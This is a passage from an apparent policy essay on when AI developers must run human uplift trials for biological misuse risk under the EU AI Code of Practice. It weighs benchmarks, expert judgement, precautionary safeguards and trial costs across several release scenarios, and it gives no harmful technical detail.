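A developer that relied on the second test could conclude that the model had more practical knowledge than most experts, while one that relied on the third could conclude that a typical expert was still better at fixing a failed experiment. Neither test measures how much a beginner would gain from using the model.

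UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a planned University of Virginia study of how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. About 150 students of biology and related fields will write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols, using either a leading AI model or a web search. The company Signature Science will score the protocols and then try to carry them out, without knowing which group wrote them.

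This design addresses a weakness of desk-based trials, in which graders can only estimate whether a plan would work. It separates the quality of the instructions from the skill of the person following them. As announced, though, the comparison uses only one AI model. It can show which kinds of question best predict people's performance, but researchers would need several models to learn whether a higher benchmark score goes with greater uplift. Stephen Turner, who leads the project, says there has been little research on this. Benchmarks may become a better substitute for trials in a few years, but for now a high score cannot conclusively rule anything out.

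Developers also ask experts how much a model would help others. OpenAI had seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists use ChatGPT agent without its safeguards for three to five hours each. The specialists thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could make somewhat experienced people lose months of work.

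These judgements are plausible and specific, and they cost much less than a trial. But virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial, both with and without AI. Experts may forget which parts of their work are hard for beginners. Their opinions are more useful for finding a model's errors than for predicting success rates.

### Can a developer rely on someone else's trial?

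A developer might cite a trial that another organisation has already run. The Code requires signatories to gather research that is not tied to one model, and the control arm of an independent trial is a good example. It measures what novices achieve without AI, so a developer does not need to measure this again for each release.

The AI arm is less transferable, because signatories have to evaluate their own model and a null result for older models is poor evidence that a newer one is harmless. A clear positive result for a weaker model would be good evidence that a stronger one is dangerous, so a trial of another model can better support a decision to add safeguards than a decision to go without them.

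The best version of this substitute is a trial by another body that includes the developer's own model. Access need not be an obstacle, since the American and British government AI institutes both tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025). If such a body ran a rigorous trial of the same model, the developer would have no good reason to repeat it. But somebody still has to pay for the trial, and if every developer waits for another organisation to run one, there will be no trial to rely on.

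### Assuming the danger instead of measuring it

A developer can also treat a model as dangerous without proof and apply the safeguards at once. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, which it classified as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Its list of biological evaluations for the model includes benchmarks, red-teaming and expert assessments but no uplift trial.

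Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as a practice other developers should follow.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 two months earlier looks similar, but it followed a trial. The result was too close to the company's threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model required them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Like the Code's rule about less advanced methods, this policy put the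 burden of proof on a developer that wanted to do less.

Both companies could act quickly because they had prepared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on the safeguards before any of its models needed them.

A small trial can easily miss a dangerous effect, and a developer avoids that error by assuming the effect exists. The Code may also support this approach, because its recitals treat an alternative method as an advance in the state of the art if a signatory can show that it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently.

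The developer does not learn how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. The Code requires it to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, and assuming that the model is over some threshold gives only a rough idea of the full-ability risk. The developer also has to test its safeguards more thoroughly when more depends on them, so it saves less work than it seems to. Outsiders may find the safeguards hard to check. A July 2025 blog post, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticized OpenAI's standard for security controls as so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it.

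Assuming that a model has crossed one threshold also doesn't settle whether it has crossed the next. For each major risk, signatories must define levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 treats the model as able to help people make known weapons, but Anthropic still had to decide whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It ran small uplift trials partly for that purpose. The company also warned that a well-resourced state might obtain the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it. Filters on the public version would not help then, but knowing the size of the uplift would help the company decide how much to spend on preventing theft.

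Legitimate users bear part of the burden when a developer assumes danger instead of running a trial. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. About two months later, it reduced these diversions by roughly 85%, mainly by allowing more everyday health and educational questions, but professional biology research and drug development remained blocked on the general version. Anthropic thought this was better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months, which is probably right. Still, assuming danger isn't always the less burdensome option, because it can spare the developer a trial while placing a larger burden on scientists.

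A developer that has applied the safeguards also has less reason to find out whether they were needed. In June 2026, more than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether its newest model crossed the threshold for known weapons. It said it may analyse such a question in less detail once the safeguards are in place. This is sensible for one company, but if every developer does the same, nobody learns how much models help people.

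At the necessity step, then, a developer can justify applying safeguards by assuming that a model is dangerous, without running a trial. But that assumption cannot replace the evidence a trial would provide about how strong the safeguards must be or when it would be safe to relax them.

### Is the cost excessive?

The last step is to compare the burden with the benefit. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Suppose that a misuse disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. The trial would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of the disaster by

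$1.9 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0000019,

or about two in a million. If we value each life at $10 million, a figure of the size that American agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, 100,000 deaths would also amount to $1 trillion.

After seeing Active Site's results, forecasters gave a median probability of 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million, for a human-caused outbreak on this scale in 2028. The trial would break even if it lowered that probability by two in a million, about a thousandth of the risk. By this measure, $1.9 million is hard to call excessive, at least for a company that can afford it.

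However, a trial does not lower the risk by itself. It has value only if its result could change a decision, such as whether to strengthen safeguards, delay a release or restrict access. A fuller calculation has to include the chance of that happening:

expected benefit = P × D × R × H

P is the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift, and D is the chance that the trial detects it. R is how much the developer's response would then lower the probability of a disaster, and H is the damage the disaster would do.

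Suppose that P is 10% and R is one in 10,000. For D, we can use 73%, the chance that Active Site's trial had of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The expected benefit is

0.10 × 0.73 × 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $7.3 million.

The trial could also raise a false alarm. In this example, the model has a 90% chance of being harmless, and a test at the 5% level will find an effect in a harmless model one time in 20. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million, the expected cost of a false alarm is 0.90 × 0.05 × $50 million = $2.25 million. Subtracting this and the price of the trial leaves a net benefit of about $3 million.

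Only the 73% comes from a real trial, and R is especially uncertain. If R were ten times smaller, the expected benefit would be $730,000, less than the trial's price. If R were ten times larger, the benefit would be $73 million. The calculation therefore can't prove that a trial is worthwhile, but it shows what a developer and a regulator would have to argue about.

If the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the trial found, R is zero, and so is the expected benefit, however large the possible damage. The main weakness of the simple break-even calculation is that nearly any safety project costing $1.9 million would pass it if someone claimed that the project lowered the risk by two in a million. The developer might do more good by spending the money on testing safeguards.

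A company should not be able to avoid a trial by saying that it would ignore the result. The AI Office could also act on the evidence, since the Commission has the power to restrict or recall a model. Whether a trial is proportionate should depend on whether any plausible result would change what a responsible developer or a regulator should do. If a company decides in advance which results would lead it to activate safeguards, as METR advises, it can also tell whether its trial has a purpose.

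If a developer already assumes its model is dangerous, a trial might be most useful for loosening restrictions. For example, if a large enough trial ruled out a dangerous effect in some area of biology, Anthropic could reopen that area to scientists.

Delaying a release can cost more than the trial itself. If a developer lost $100 million in sales by postponing a release until the trial ended, the example's $3 million net benefit would become a $97 million loss. This is a strong argument against making every release wait for a laboratory trial, but a much weaker one against periodic trials that run alongside releases.

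### A leading closed model

Suppose a large developer is about to release the most capable model on the market. The model outscores experts on biology tests and will be available only through the developer's own service.

The best argument for exempting a developer from a trial is that the developer already treats the model as dangerous. It has installed filters, tested them and restricted the riskiest uses to approved customers. A trial before release would probably lead to the same precautions, and it would delay the model's benefits by at least several weeks. If a later trial revealed a problem, the developer could tighten the filters on its own service.

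The best argument against exempting a developer is that nobody else can supply the missing evidence. No earlier trial covers abilities that only this model has, and the benchmarks it has beaten can't rule out the danger. The developer can easily afford the $1.9 million for a trial. It may also have designed its safeguards for the threshold it assumes the model has crossed, while the difficult decision is about the next threshold, as it was for Mythos 5.

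The argument against exempting developers is stronger for desk-based trials, because a well-prepared developer can finish one before a release. Proportionality doesn't justify skipping one on a leading model.

The developer has a good case for being exempt from laboratory trials before release, but not permanently. It could instead contribute to a shared trial every six months. The Code requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. They must also update a report if new developments undermine the evaluations behind it. A laboratory trial that finished after release could therefore still affect how the developer protects the model.

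### A minor update to an assessed model

A developer often follows one release with a slightly improved version, or with a cheaper model that is less capable than its best one. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as less capable than its larger models, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

A developer has a strong case for exemption here because the trial's result is unlikely to change anything. Anthropic gives this reason in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, where it says it may omit uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier". The Code's relief for similarly safe models and its rule against duplicating assessments support Anthropic's position.

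The results of a small trial might also reflect chance more than the model's effect. In Anthropic's crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team. When the company repeated the exercise with the slightly more capable Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did marginally better overall. With five or six teams, differences between the people are enough to explain the change, and the improved model probably did not make generalists worse.

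The best argument against exemption is that small improvements add up, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI made this argument for ChatGPT agent, writing that each recent gain might look minor in isolation but that together they could move a model across the threshold. The Code limits the problem by requiring a reference model that has completed the full assessment or predates the Code. But the relevant appendix does not expressly stop a developer from using each assessed update as the reference for the next and disregarding a minor gain each time.

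A less capable model is not necessarily safer either, because its safeguards may be weaker. Fable 5, for example, has stricter biology filters than Anthropic's other models, and it passes the questions it blocks to Opus 5. This may be safe, since Opus 5 is weaker at biology, but the comparison has to include the safeguards, as the third condition for a similarly safe model requires.

The developer should get the exemption if it compares the update with the last model it tested on people. Once the total improvement since that model is large enough to change what novices or experts could do, the next update is no longer minor, even if it is only slightly better than its predecessor. A model can also lose its status as a reference, for example because a later trial shows that it is more dangerous than the developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another reference or carry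 out the assessments it skipped.

### An open-weight release by a smaller firm

The hardest case is a company with annual revenue of $10 million that wants to publish a model for anyone to download. The Active Site trial would cost it almost a fifth of that revenue. The company cannot recall the model after release, and users could remove its safeguards.

The company's best argument is that its model may add little to what is already available. If a more capable model is free to download, an attacker would use that one. The Code applies this reasoning to security by exempting a model from its anti-theft measures if at least one downloadable model is more capable. The Code has no equivalent exemption for evaluations, but the company could try to use the downloadable model as its reference. It would need full information about that model, including its parameters, and the model would have to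 meet the other conditions for a reference.

A small company whose model is far behind the leading ones may do better to argue that the rules for the most capable models should not apply to it at all than to ask for an exemption from one test. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

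The trial would add about 14% to the computing cost of training a model with 10²⁵ calculations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would need about 7 million hours for that training, which would cost roughly $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Newer chips would make training cheaper, so the trial would add a larger percentage. Still, a company that can raise millions of dollars to train a model can't easily claim that it is unable to raise any money to test it.

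The strongest argument against exempting a developer is that neither of the usual alternatives to a trial works once people can download the model. METR's proposal to test models after release works only if the developer can still correct a mistake. The other alternative is to assume the model is dangerous and add filters, but filters on the company's own service do not protect a copy on someone else's computer. A trial before publication may be the last chance to gather evidence that could change the decision to publish. Article 56 also ties proportionality to the risk, and an attack would do the same damage whether the company that trained the model was large or small.

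The company could avoid both paying for its own trial and publishing an untested model by selling access through its own service, submitting the model to a shared trial, and publishing the parameters later if the results were reassuring. The Code's examples of safety measures include initially limiting a model to approved users and not offering its parameters for download. The company would lose some time and some of the attention that open models attract, but it could still correct mistakes before publishing the parameters.

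The exemption should therefore depend on what the model adds. If better models are already free to download, requiring a laboratory trial would be disproportionate. If the model would be the most capable one available to download, and its biology scores are at or above expert level, the company's size does not justify skipping the trial. A company that cannot pay for a trial or join one can keep the model's parameters private until someone has tested it.
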